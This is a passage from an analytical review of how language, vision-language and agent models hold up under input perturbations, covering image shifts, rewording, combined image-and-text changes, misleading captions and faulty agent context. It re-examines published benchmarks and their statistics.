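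A decisive test would use one dataset and many models that all score well above chance. It would measure the drop under each kind of rewording against a separate clean run or a separate half of the questions, then compare models with equal clean accuracy. If robustness is only a by-product of accuracy, those models should have nearly equal drops, and the gpt-oss pair on BoolQ should be an exception. If their drops differ but perturbations are interchangeable, the model that loses the most accuracy to synonyms should also lose the most to typos and padding. The closest existing estimate is the partial correlation of 0.30 on MMLU, but its interval includes both zero and a fairly strong correlation.

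## Vision-language models: does a fragile eye go with a fragile ear for wording?

Synonyms and typos both act on text. A vision-language model also receives an image, which a separate vision encoder processes before the language part uses it. Blur and rewording therefore affect different parts of the model first, so comparing them is a harder test of whether robustness is a single trait than comparing two kinds of text change.

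The most detailed study of both image and wording changes is *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*. In one of its examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "yes" when asked whether there are two monarch butterflies in an image. Shifting the image two pixels to the left changes the answer to "no", and so does rephrasing the question.

### Questions that survive every change

The study makes 27 altered copies of each image:

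- eight sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels, where the strip pushed out on one side reappears on the other
- eight copies with a border added or trimmed off
- three copies shrunk to 90%, two of them padded back to the original size
- two rotations by 30 degrees
- six copies with a short red text near the centre, such as: Answer "No"

Most of these changes are harmless, but the red texts give the model an answer, so they are closer to misleading captions than to blur. To vary the wording, a language model rephrases each question ten ways and translates it into eleven languages.

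The study then collects the model's answers to the original and to all altered versions of one kind. If p_a is the share of versions that receive answer a, the entropy of the answers is

H = −Σ p_a log p_a.

Entropy is zero if every version receives the same answer, and it rises as the answers spread out. A question counts as stable only if its entropy is zero, so one different answer out of 28 makes it unstable. The model ran without random sampling, so a changed answer always comes from a changed input.

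The main results are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 questions about photographs. A single image change altered 7% of the answers on average, and 36% of the answers changed at least once. If every image change had an independent 7% chance of altering each answer, 86% of the answers would have changed at least once, so the same answers must be changing repeatedly.

Questions whose answers flip under image changes are also more likely to flip under rephrasing. In the study, 71% of the questions were stable under all image changes, 67% under all rephrasings and 55% under both. The other shares in the table follow from these three. The shares in brackets are what we would expect if the two kinds of stability were unrelated; for the first cell, that is 0.71 × 0.67, or 48%.

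| | Stable under rephrasing | Unstable under rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Stable under image changes | 55% (48%) | 16% (23%) |
| Unstable under image changes | 12% (19%) | 17% (10%) |

Of the 33 questions that were unstable under rephrasing, 17 (52%) were also unstable under image changes, compared with 12 of the other 67 (18%).

The dependence between the two kinds of stability is probably real but modest, though the paper's figures don't fully agree. Its text puts the overlap at about 50%, barely above the expected 48%, but it also reports a correlation of 0.26, which corresponds to an overlap of about 53%. And if the answers to 36% of the questions changed under some image change, 64% were stable, not 71%, which would lower the expected overlap to 43%.

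### Mostly a matter of confidence

Low confidence could cause both kinds of instability, since a low-confidence answer may change under any perturbation. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* tests this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another, even when the relation is nonlinear. Among questions with similar confidence, the mutual information between the two entropies was 27.6% of its overall value, so confidence accounts for almost three-quarters of the dependence.

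The paper takes the remaining quarter as a sign of a direct link between the two channels, but this may overstate the evidence. The calculation sorts each of the three quantities into ten bins, which spreads at most 7,600 questions over up to 1,000 cells, and estimates of mutual information tend to be too high when cells contain few questions. However, the ratio hardly changed when the number of bins changed.

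A partial correlation suggests the same conclusion. Confidence correlates at 0.76 with stability under image changes and at 0.28 with stability under rephrasing. Controlling for confidence reduces the correlation between the two kinds of stability from 0.26 to 0.08.

Accuracy also suggests that the model is guessing on most of the unstable questions. It answered 78.7% of all questions correctly and 88% of those that were stable under image changes, which implies about 56% on the unstable ones. Most NaturalBench questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would get 50% of those right.

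Questions that are unstable for one model are often unstable for others too. Across five open-weight models, pairwise correlations in stability under image changes ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, with the highest between the two Qwen models. A simple classifier given only which questions were stable for the open-weight models could identify 40% of the questions that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly, and 92% of its picks were right. Using Gemini's own confidence identified only 21% at the same precision. Someone who can't see inside a commercial model could therefore use cheaper models to decide which of its answers to check.

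These results don't show how models rank, because all the figures on rephrasing come from one model. They provide only one data point for a correlation across models. Suppose a second model were stable on 90% of the questions under image changes, on 50% under rephrasing and on 49% under both. Its item-level correlation would be 0.27, almost the same as Qwen's. Yet it would be much more robust than Qwen to image changes and much less robust to rephrasing, so the correlation across the two models would be −1.

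### The same shifts, a different response to red text

The study does compare models on image changes alone. For each kind of change, the table gives the percentage of images for which at least one such change altered the model's answer. The study tested GPT-4o and Gemini on only the first 560 images, so small differences between them and the other models mean little.

| Model | Sideways shift | Border added or trimmed | Rotation | Red text |
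|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 18 | 15 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17 | 17 | 16 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 24 | 21 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17 | 17 | 17 | 25 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 14 | 13 | 27 | 13 |
| InternVL | 14 | 14 | 21 | 12 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11 | 11 | 14 | 9 |

Shifts affected GPT-4o and Gemini about equally, but red text changed GPT-4o's answer for 92% of the images and Gemini's for 41%. A buyer who tested only shifts would miss this difference.

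Across the seven models, the figures for shifts correlate at 0.98 with those for borders, but only at 0.46 with those for rotation and 0.47 with those for red text. Shifts and borders are nearly the same test, but rotation and red text are not, even though an average over image perturbations would include all four.

The 92% probably reflects GPT-4o's tendency to follow written instructions more than any difficulty seeing the image. On average, about two of the six red texts per image (34%) changed its answer. Two of the six are instructions to answer "Maybe" or "I don't know", which would change the answer to any yes-or-no question if the model followed them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also responds to such instructions. When the red text was an instruction to answer "No", its accuracy fell from 73% to 52% on questions whose correct answer was yes, and rose from 81% to 92% on those whose correct answer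 was no. The same text made almost no difference on questions with options A and B.

LLaVA-1.5-7B is the most stable model in every column except scaling, which the table omits and where it ties with two others. It is also old and fairly weak. It shrinks each image to 336 by 336 pixels, which may make small shifts and red text harder to detect. A model can be stable while giving wrong answers, so these percentages can't replace accuracy drops.

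In a smaller comparison, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) tested a compressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B and SmolVLM2-500M, a model small enough for a phone. Both lost 3 points under blur, but on questions with a negation, Qwen lost 20.8 points and SmolVLM2 lost 33.2. However, the blur test used only 100 images, so a 3-point drop is three images. Adding a negation also changes what the question asks, so it isn't a perturbation in the sense used here.

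### Thirteen models reading charts

To calculate a correlation across models, we need each model's performance drop under both image and text perturbations. *CHAOS* (Moured, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports both for 13 models that answer questions about charts. The benchmark has ten image perturbations, such as blur, warping, speckles and bleeding ink, and five text perturbations, four that alter characters and one that replaces words.

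Each perturbation has three severity levels. A study with 42 participants set the levels for images. At the easy level, at least 90% of participants could still read the chart and answer correctly, while at the hard level only one had to be able to. Some of the hard images may therefore have lost the information needed to answer the question.

Each drop in the table is the average over the three severities, in percentage points. The last column is the benchmark's own robustness score (higher is better). The last five models were fine-tuned for charts.

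| Model | Clean accuracy | Image drop | Text drop | Published robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 87.8 | 17.6 | 9.7 | 85.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 81.3 | 18.8 | 8.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 13.2 | 8.9 | 81.3 |
| InternVL2 | 85.1 | 22.6 | 11.8 | 81.1 |
| DocOwl1.5 | 70.5 | 19.5 | 8.9 | 78.0 |
| DocOwl2 | 69.7 | 19.8 | 9.0 | 77.6 |
| UReader | 59.3 | 18.8 | 9.1 | 75.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 60.0 | 21.8 | 12.6 | 73.4 |
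| ChartMoE | 84.5 | 24.3 | 11.5 | 80.4 |
| TinyChart | 83.6 | 29.0 | 22.4 | 73.5 |
| ChartLlama | 75.3 | 38.2 | 18.9 | 68.3 |
| ChartAst | 79.9 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 61.5 |
| ChartInstruct | 66.6 | 39.2 | 31.4 | 60.0 |

The paper doesn't report a correlation between the two drops, but the correlation calculated from its results is 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 0.98. Taken at face value, this would be the strongest evidence yet that models more robust to changes in images are also more robust to changes in wording.

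However, the chart models at the bottom of the table produce most of this correlation, and some of their figures are doubtful. ChartAst has a clean accuracy of 79.9% in the main results but 56.6% in the appendix, and its scores on altered questions fit the lower figure much better. With 56.6% as the baseline, its image drop would shrink from 42.8 to 19.6 points and its text drop from 33.5 to 10.3, so neither would be unusual. The doubtful clean score adds about 23 points to both drops, which is an extreme case of the shared-baseline effect.

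The clean scores of ChartInstruct and TinyChart also differ between the main results and the appendix. ChartLlama's text average includes three scores between 17% and 20%. The scores at neighbouring severities are all above 74%, so these three look like misprints for values in the high seventies.

Without these four models, the correlation falls to 0.70 (interval 0.07 to 0.93). It falls to 0.65 (interval −0.11 to 0.93) if ChartMoE, the only remaining chart specialist, is also left out. The doubtful figures also weaken the paper's finding that models fine-tuned for charts are less robust than general ones.

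Clean accuracy doesn't explain the 0.70 correlation among the nine remaining models. It hardly correlates with either drop (0.15 for images and 0.06 for text), and adjusting for it leaves the correlation at 0.70. Noise in the clean score shared by both drops can't explain much of the correlation either. With about 2,500 test questions, the sampling error of a clean score is roughly one point, which would add about 0.15 to the correlation.

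The remaining correlation is moderately strong, but its interval is very wide. A general robustness trait could explain it, but so could skill at reading damaged text, since most chart questions require reading labels and numbers. Questions about photographs without text would depend much less on that skill. The nine models also aren't independent, because DocOwl1.5 and DocOwl2 are versions of the same model and have almost identical drops.

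### A robustness score that mostly measures accuracy

The last column of the table shows how an aggregate score can lose sight of the drops. GPT-4o has a smaller image drop and a smaller text drop than Qwen2.5-VL, but a lower robustness score. For clean accuracy C and accuracy A_x at severity x, both as fractions, Moured and colleagues average this quantity over severities:

1 − (1 − A_x) / ((A_x/C)² + 1/C).

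They then average the image and text results. They describe the score as 1 for a model that loses nothing and 0 for one that fails completely, but the formula doesn't match that description. A model with 60% clean accuracy scores 0.85 if it loses nothing and 0.40 if it gets every altered question wrong. A model with 90% clean accuracy that gets every altered question wrong scores only 0.10.

The score largely follows clean accuracy. Across the nine models with consistent figures, the two correlate at 0.90, and the score's text-perturbation part correlates with clean accuracy at 0.97. Because the image and text scores both contain clean accuracy, they also correlate more strongly with each other (0.84) than the image and text drops do (0.70). A buyer may well want a score that rewards accuracy, but accuracy under perturbation would be a simpler one.

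TrustGen (Huang et al., 2025) also scores vision-language models by modality, but it measures the share of unchanged answers instead of accuracy, so it doesn't fill the gap.

### Which channel hurts more?

Two earlier benchmark studies reached opposite conclusions about whether models are more sensitive to image or text changes. Qiu and colleagues (2022) concluded that image changes hurt more, while Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, concluded that text changes do.

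Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the benchmarks' tasks. One of the main tasks in the 2022 benchmark is retrieval, where the model has to find the right caption for a photograph or the right photograph for a caption, which it can't do without the image. The 2023 benchmark mostly uses questions about images, many of which can be answered from the wording alone. When Chen and colleagues replaced every image with a blank one, the models kept more than half of their accuracy on all three question datasets. Ruining the image therefore has a limited effect on these questions, but ruining the wording can make them impossible to answer.

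The choice of perturbations also affects the comparison. In the retrieval results of Qiu and colleagues, the model ALBEF lost 8.7% of its clean score on the Flickr30K photographs under the average image change and 4.5% under the average text change. But neighbouring-key typos alone lowered its score by 12.4%. The text average is low partly because it includes gentle changes, such as a more formal style, which reduce the score by almost nothing. If the text average had covered only typos, ALBEF would have appeared more fragile to text changes than to image changes.

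Models also differ in whether text or image perturbations hurt them more, so there may be no general answer. CLIP, used without further training on the task, lost slightly more performance to text perturbations than to image ones on both retrieval datasets, while most of the other models lost more to image perturbations.

To tell whether the drops correlate, we need results for individual models, not just which channel causes larger drops on average. The retrieval results include relative drops for seven models. The table shows correlations calculated from these drops beside those for charts.

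| Task | Models | Correlation of image and text drops | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart questions, all models | 13 | 0.93 | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| Chart questions, consistent figures only | 9 | 0.70 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| Retrieval, Flickr30K | 7 | 0.85 | 0.26 to 0.98 |
| Retrieval, COCO | 6 | −0.10 | −0.84 to 0.78 |

The two retrieval rows use almost the same models and the same perturbations, but different photographs and captions. On Flickr30K, two models, ViLT and TCL without further training, lost far more than the rest under both image and text changes, and they account for most of the correlation. On COCO, these two again lost the most under image changes, but CLIP lost the most under text changes. The intervals are so wide that the two correlations could have the same true value. The drops are also relative, so they share a denominator, and two of the models appear twice, with and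 without further training on the task.

Chen and colleagues tested ways of adapting one base model instead of a range of independent models, so their results can't add a row. The results are more useful for comparing training methods. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while most of the model stays fixed. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each task, a single adapter for all tasks, and an intermediate version in which the tasks shared half of each adapter. On GQA, a set of questions about what a photograph shows, the model with the half-shared adapter kept 89.4% of its clean accuracy under the most severe image changes, and the one with the single adapter kept 82.5%. Under text changes, they kept 68.2% and 67.5%, respectively.

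The more compact Compacter method gave a similar result. Switching from separate modules to a single one lowered the share kept under image changes from 88.9% to 82.6%, while the share kept under text changes rose slightly, from 67.4% to 67.9%. With LoRA, a third method, the same switch lowered both shares, by 8.6 points for images and 4.8 for text. So in two of these three comparisons, a change in training made the model less robust to altered images but hardly affected its robustness to altered wording.

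## Cross-modal and combined perturbations: is the joint drop predictable?

A phone user may take a blurred photo of a label and mistype the question about it. If the separate accuracy drops from image and text perturbations could together predict accuracy when both occur, benchmarks could skip combined perturbations, whose number grows quickly. Wan and Wang, for example, have 40 single perturbations for each question and 400 combinations.

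### Two baselines for a combined perturbation

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly on clean inputs, 72% with altered text and 64% with altered images. The additive baseline assumes that the drops add up. They are 8 and 16 points, so the predicted joint accuracy is 80 − 24 = 56%. The multiplicative baseline assumes that the retained shares multiply. The model keeps 90% of its clean accuracy with altered text and 80% with altered images, so with both it should keep 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, which is 57.6% accuracy. In symbols, the predictions are

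additive: A_T + A_I − C

multiplicative: A_T × A_I / C.

The interaction is the observed joint accuracy minus the baseline. A negative interaction means the combination does more damage than predicted. If the model in the example scores 57% with both inputs altered, the interaction is +1.0 points under the additive baseline and −0.6 under the multiplicative one. The same result could therefore support a claim either that the perturbations partly cancel or that they compound.

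The two baselines differ by D_T × D_I / C, which is small for mild perturbations and large for severe ones. If clean accuracy is 80% and each perturbation alone lowers it by 40 points, the additive baseline predicts 0% accuracy under both, while the multiplicative baseline predicts 20%.

Each baseline also implies how much the questions broken by one perturbation overlap with those broken by the other. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly on clean inputs. Altered text breaks 10 of them, altered images break 20, and the combination breaks exactly those that either change breaks alone. If no question is in both groups, 30 fail, as the additive baseline predicts. If the groups are unrelated, they share two questions and 28 fail, as the multiplicative baseline predicts. If the 10 are all among the 20, only 20 fail. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, questions that were unstable under rephrasing also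 tended to be unstable under image changes, so a joint drop somewhat smaller than both baselines would be unsurprising, even if neither perturbation changes the other's effect.

### Average drops that add up

Wan and Wang crossed five image families (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) with five kinds of text edit, each at four strengths. They tested four models on every combination, so the average additive baseline is clean accuracy minus twice the average single drop. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

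| Model | Clean accuracy | One channel altered | Both altered | Additive baseline | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.33 | 40.00 | 38.58 | 38.67 | −0.09 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.13 | 67.90 | 66.63 | 66.67 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.47 | 69.38 | 67.28 | 67.29 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.60 | 74.28 | 72.96 | 72.96 | 0.00 |

The single drops predict the joint result almost perfectly. The multiplicative baseline would be at most 0.06 points higher, which is too small a difference to determine which baseline is better. The perturbations were also mild, with average single drops of about one to two points, so the results may not hold for severe ones.

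### Failures that single tests miss

Models get some questions wrong only when perturbations are combined, which the averages don't show. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 540 questions correctly on the clean input and under all 40 single perturbations, but got 28.7% of them wrong under at least one combination. The figure was 25.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 21.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 61.4% for BLIP-2, though only 145 questions qualified for BLIP-2.

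Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 540 questions under 400 combinations of perturbations each, and only 0.5% of its answers were wrong. These errors were concentrated on a minority of questions. If they had been spread randomly, about 87% of the questions would have had at least one wrong answer.

Two perturbations can cause a failure together that neither causes alone, even if they don't interact. Suppose the model's margin in favor of the right answer is 3, and blur and typos each reduce it by 2. Either one alone leaves a margin of 1, but together they reduce it to -1, so the answer changes only when both are present.

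Such failures push the joint drop above the additive baseline. Questions that each perturbation breaks on its own push it below, because they count towards both single drops but only once towards the joint drop. In Wan and Wang's averages, these two effects and the effect of any wrong answers that a perturbation happened to correct must have nearly cancelled out.

Random variation between runs explains few of the failures. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed combinations for the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while less than 1% of matched combinations that had passed failed when repeated. They also checked 71 of the most doubtful failures by hand and upheld 57.

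Testing only the strongest perturbations also misses failures. Among questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B failed under a weaker combination. The text edits are resampled at each strength, so a weaker setting may damage a crucial word that the strongest one leaves intact.

The riskiest combinations are similar across models. Wan and Wang ranked the combinations by how often they had broken the other three models on different images. Running 25 tests per question in this order found about 80% of the vulnerable questions for each Qwen model, compared with 65% to 68% when starting with the strongest combinations. A developer can therefore use results from older models to decide how to test a new one, but this doesn't show which model is more robust.

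### Text, images and sound

*Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that also take audio. Each of its 273 questions comes with text, sound, and a picture or video. The study tested 14 models on 14 single perturbations and a small set of combinations, and four of those models on a larger set of 29 combinations. The table shows accuracy at the highest severity with missing words in the text, with a noisy image, and with both. The baselines are calculated from the paper's figures.

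| Model | Clean | Missing words | Noisy image | Both | Additive baseline | Multiplicative baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 77.8 | 62.0 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0 | 67.4 | 67.8 | 71.4 | 54.2 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.6 | 64.1 | 70.4 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 61.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 74.5 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 65.1 | 54.1 | 55.4 |

The interactions are all positive, ranging from 5 to 17 points, so the combination does much less damage than either baseline predicts. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern on average for every pairing of channels and for all three together. They conclude that the most harmful single perturbation largely determines the joint drop.

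But the joint results are suspiciously good. All four models did better with missing words and a noisy image than with missing words alone, and it is hard to see why noise would help. Removing more words also raised accuracy in all 14 models when the image was very noisy, although in the two models with detailed results it lowered accuracy when the image was clean. Kang and colleagues suggest that models may rely differently on the image when the text is visibly damaged. They could be right, but a flaw in how the combined inputs were built would also affect every model, so the agreement between models doesn't show which explanation is correct.

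Filtering probably distorts the results for combinations that involve sound. Annotators removed altered images and recordings that people could no longer interpret, including more than half of the most severely muted recordings, so the remaining questions may be easier than the full set used for clean accuracy. With a slightly noisy image and partly muted sound, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.3%, three points above its clean accuracy. Measuring an interaction properly requires clean, single-perturbation and joint scores on the same questions, which Wan and Wang have.

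The drops reflect more than lost information. On altered inputs that people had confirmed were still answerable, the models' scores fell 5.5 to 10.9 points more than human annotators' did.

### Correlations across models

Kang and colleagues' results for all 14 models allow a comparison of single drops across three channels. Averaging each model's drops over the four text, seven image and three audio perturbations at the highest severity gives these correlations:

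| Channels | Correlation of drops | After adjusting for clean accuracy | Expected if only noise varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and images | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Text and audio | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Images and audio | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The last column shows the shared-baseline effect, which was 0.5 for two single drops but is larger for averages. Averaging over k perturbations reduces the noise in the perturbed scores but leaves the noise in the clean score untouched. If all models were equally fragile, two averages over k and m perturbations would correlate at

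1/√((1 + 1/k)(1 + 1/m)).

None of the observed correlations exceeds this value. The test is small enough for noise to matter, since four extra correct answers on the clean questions would add 1.5 points to all three average drops, about as much as the models typically differ. Ten of the 14 models also belong to the Gemini or Qwen lineages. The correlations look substantial, but for these reasons they are weak evidence of a shared trait.

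Both studies give full results for combined perturbations for only four models. In Wan and Wang's results, the joint drop correlates at 0.999 with the average single drop. Simply adding the image and text drops would produce a correlation this high, because their sum is exactly twice their average. The sum would also correlate at about 0.71 with either drop alone, even if the two drops were unrelated.

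In the table of missing words and noisy images, the joint drop correlates at only 0.33 with the sum of the single drops. With four models, the 95% interval runs from −0.92 to 0.98, so the correlation is almost uninformative.

Wan and Wang also report a comparison that avoids the overlap. They used only questions that all four models answered correctly on clean inputs, and counted joint failures only where every model had passed both corresponding single tests. The entries are percentages of answers that became wrong.

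| Model | Image altered | Text altered | Both altered, after passing each alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 9.7 | 11.4 | 2.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.25 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.22 |

The four models rank in the same order on joint failures as on image failures, but in a different order on text failures. This is at most a hint that fragility to image changes predicts which models will fail when both inputs are altered. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match one time in 24, and the joint ranking was compared with two others. Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B are also practically tied on joint failures, so their order could easily be reversed.

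### Searching for the smallest harmful change

Weissl and colleagues looked for perturbations that make a model fail while changing the input as little as possible. They tested four models on drawing boxes around named objects in ImageNet photographs and driving scenes. For each image, an evolutionary search tried mixtures of perturbations, kept the most promising and varied them again. They ran the search separately for image changes, text changes and both together.

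On photographs with one object, Qwen3-VL-4B failed in 5% of cases when only the image was changed and InternVL3.5-8B failed in 78%, if an empty answer counts as a failure. When only the text was changed, they failed in 94% and 88% of cases, and when both were changed, in 90% and 97%. The two models had different weaknesses even though the language part of InternVL3.5-8B started from a Qwen3 model. The comparison is rough because each model was tested only on photographs it could handle unaltered.

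In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and scene type, joint changes and text changes alone did not differ significantly in how often they caused failures, under any definition of failure. But in 12 of the 16, the joint search needed significantly smaller text edits. Testing one channel at a time can therefore overstate a model's robustness to small perturbations.

The additive and multiplicative baselines don't apply to these results. The joint search divides one budget between image and text, so it can't apply both changes at full strength. It also looks for each image's worst case, whereas an accuracy drop averages over perturbations chosen in advance.

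Unclear prompts may explain some of the failures. The text changes included sound-alike words, such as "ella font" for "elephant". Human participants rejected the prompt as unclear in 22% of their assessments of the Qwen cases. When they accepted a case, though, they located the objects much more accurately than the models did.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. On driving scenes, the joint search made Kimi-VL misplace its boxes in 10% of cases, but the search succeeded in 100% of cases when badly formatted answers also counted as failures.

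### Robustness or trust?

Unlike the perturbations so far, which damage the evidence in one or both channels, a misleading caption leaves the image intact and adds a competing claim. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) compared misleading text with irrelevant text and images. For image classification, they put either unrelated scientific facts or a false description of the image before the question. For MMLU, which needs no image, they attached an irrelevant photograph or, for comparison, an image of random pixels. Table entries are accuracies in percent.

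| Model | Mini-ImageNet, clean | With unrelated facts | With misleading text | MMLU, random pixels | MMLU, irrelevant photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 98.9 | 98.5 | 94.9 | 63.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.3 | 99.3 | 96.3 | 69.3 | 63.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 95.6 | 94.1 | 73.0 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.3 | 93.4 | 43.5 | 46.3 | 45.2 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 92.0 | 87.1 | 13.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

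LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 2 points when given unrelated facts and 52 when given misleading text, so the content of the text causes most of the larger drop. An irrelevant photograph lowered its MMLU score by about one point, but this isn't a fair comparison with misleading text because the photograph doesn't suggest a wrong answer.

A large drop under misleading text could mean that a model processes images poorly or that it relies on text over images. The second explanation fits LLaVA-1.5-7B better, since the model classified 95% of the images correctly without the false description. A training experiment supports this. Cai and colleagues kept the image encoder fixed and trained the rest of the model on a mix of tasks that included misleading text and irrelevant images. Accuracy with misleading text rose from 43.5% to 98.1%, so the encoder must already have supplied the information the model needed.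 Step-by-step reasoning without this training didn't help, and accuracy under the worst text perturbation fell to 28.9%.

Trusting the text is an error when the question is about the image, but it may be sensible in other cases, such as when a reliable caption accompanies an unreadable photograph. A researcher could test whether a model always prefers the text or can choose between the two by making the image and text contradict each other, then asking about each in turn. A model that can choose would do well on both kinds of question, while one that always follows the text would do well only on the questions about the text.

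If models had fixed preferences for text or images, an average score would be seriously misleading. Suppose one model loses 50 points to misleading text and nothing to misleading images, while another does the reverse. Both have an average drop of 25 points, but someone with unreliable captions should choose the second model. Across many such models, the two drops would correlate negatively.

The table gives weak evidence of this. Across its five models, the drops from misleading text and from an irrelevant photograph correlate at −0.80 on MMLU, but the interval runs from −0.99 to 0.28. On OpenBookQA, another set of text questions, the correlation is only −0.26. InstructBLIP-7B also scores so low on MMLU that its accuracy cannot fall much further.

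### Training against interference

In the training experiment, Cai and colleagues also tested whether robustness carries over to new kinds of interference. They used two datasets that were absent from training, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and ARC-Challenge (science questions). They added text from scanned forms to the photographs and screenshots to the questions. The full method adds changes to the model's internal representations, chosen to cause errors, and a penalty for changing its answer when the input is perturbed. The table shows accuracy drops in points.

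| Model and test | Before training | Trained on the mixture | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, photographs with form text | 6.6 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, questions with screenshots | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, photographs with form text | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, questions with screenshots | 6.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

Training on the mixture nearly eliminated LLaVA-1.5-7B's drop under misleading text on Mini-ImageNet, but didn't reduce its drop in either of the new tests. It more than halved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's drop with screenshots, although clean accuracy on those questions fell from 85.6% to 82.9%. The full method reduced all four drops. Training can therefore improve robustness to unfamiliar interference to some extent, but good results on the interference used in training don't reliably predict it.

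The experiment can't show whether learning to ignore misleading text helps a model ignore irrelevant images, because the mixture contained both.

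## Agents: twelve families of faulty information

Because an agent works in many steps, it can recover from a faulty input by checking a file or asking the user, or it can carry the error into everything it does afterwards. It also gets information from several sources besides the user's request. *AgentPerturb* covers four of these sources and three kinds of fault, which makes twelve perturbation families. Here are examples from software work:

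| Source | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | No expiry time for stored data | An old request about something else | The wrong branch of the code |
| Procedure | No mention of a required approval | An obsolete review process beside the current one | "Merge before test" |
| Carried-over context | No error report from earlier | Discussion of an unrelated project | A setting attributed to the wrong module |
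| Tool description | A required argument left out | Several names for one operation | A hyphen in a tool's name where the real name has an underscore |

A language model writes each edit, and a second model checks that it changes only one source, leaves the goal and the correct answer unchanged, and still allows some way to finish the task. If information is missing, the agent may have to ask a simulated user, who supplies it. The "missing" families therefore partly test whether an agent asks for help.

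The researchers had to invent the context, one of the four sources, for APEX-Agents. This benchmark, one of two, has no earlier conversations, so a language model wrote one for each task and then damaged it. Each task has one clean run, which is the baseline for all twelve families. Unless that run included the undamaged conversation, the drop for context also includes the effect of adding a conversation at all.

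*AgentPerturb* uses 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, so every model has 25 clean runs and 300 perturbed runs per benchmark. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) has 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Toolathlon, from *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), has 108 tasks across 32 software applications. The 25 Toolathlon tasks are those for which all thirteen runs, one clean and twelve perturbed, finished within the computing budget. If the tasks left out were mostly ones where a perturbation sent agents into long loops, the measured drops are too small.

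### Which tasks fail together

The study correlates the twelve families with one another in five steps.

1. For model m, task i and family f, take the clean score c_mi minus the perturbed score p_mi, and divide by the model's mean clean score over all its tasks. Going from full credit to none counts as 1.25 for a model with a mean clean score of 0.8, and as 2.5 for a model with 0.4.
2. Within each family, rank these changes over all models and tasks.
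3. Use a regression to predict each rank from the task's clean-score rank and the identity of the model, and keep the remainder.
4. Correlate the remainders of one family with those of another.
5. Draw 25 tasks at random with replacement, keep all models' results on a drawn task together, and repeat the whole estimation. Doing this 2,000 times gives the 95% intervals.

| Families compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
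|---|---|---|
| Missing context and incorrect request | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.81 |
| Redundant and missing tool information | 0.61 | 0.41 to 0.79 |
| Missing context and redundant request | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.77 |
| Incorrect procedure and incorrect request (the weakest pair) | 0.13 | −0.18 to 0.46 |
| Average of the 12 pairs with the same source | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.56 |
| Average of the 18 pairs with the same fault | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.49 |
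| Average of the 36 pairs that share neither | 0.39 | 0.27 to 0.51 |

The correlations are moderate, and they are higher for families that share a source than for families that share a fault. *AgentPerturb* concludes that where the fault occurs matters more than the kind of fault. However, the difference is small, at 0.08 (interval 0.00 to 0.15). Sharing a fault does not raise the correlation, and two of the three most strongly correlated pairs share neither source nor fault.

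We can also learn little from which pairs are strongest and weakest. The intervals for single pairs have a median width of 0.51, which implies a standard error of about 0.13. If all 66 pairs had the same true correlation of 0.40 and their errors were independent, the estimates would typically range from about 0.09 to 0.71 by chance. The observed range is 0.13 to 0.66.

The 75 data points are model-task pairs from only three models on 25 tasks. The third step removes each model's average, so the correlations show whether tasks that are fragile under one family are also fragile under another, not which models are robust.

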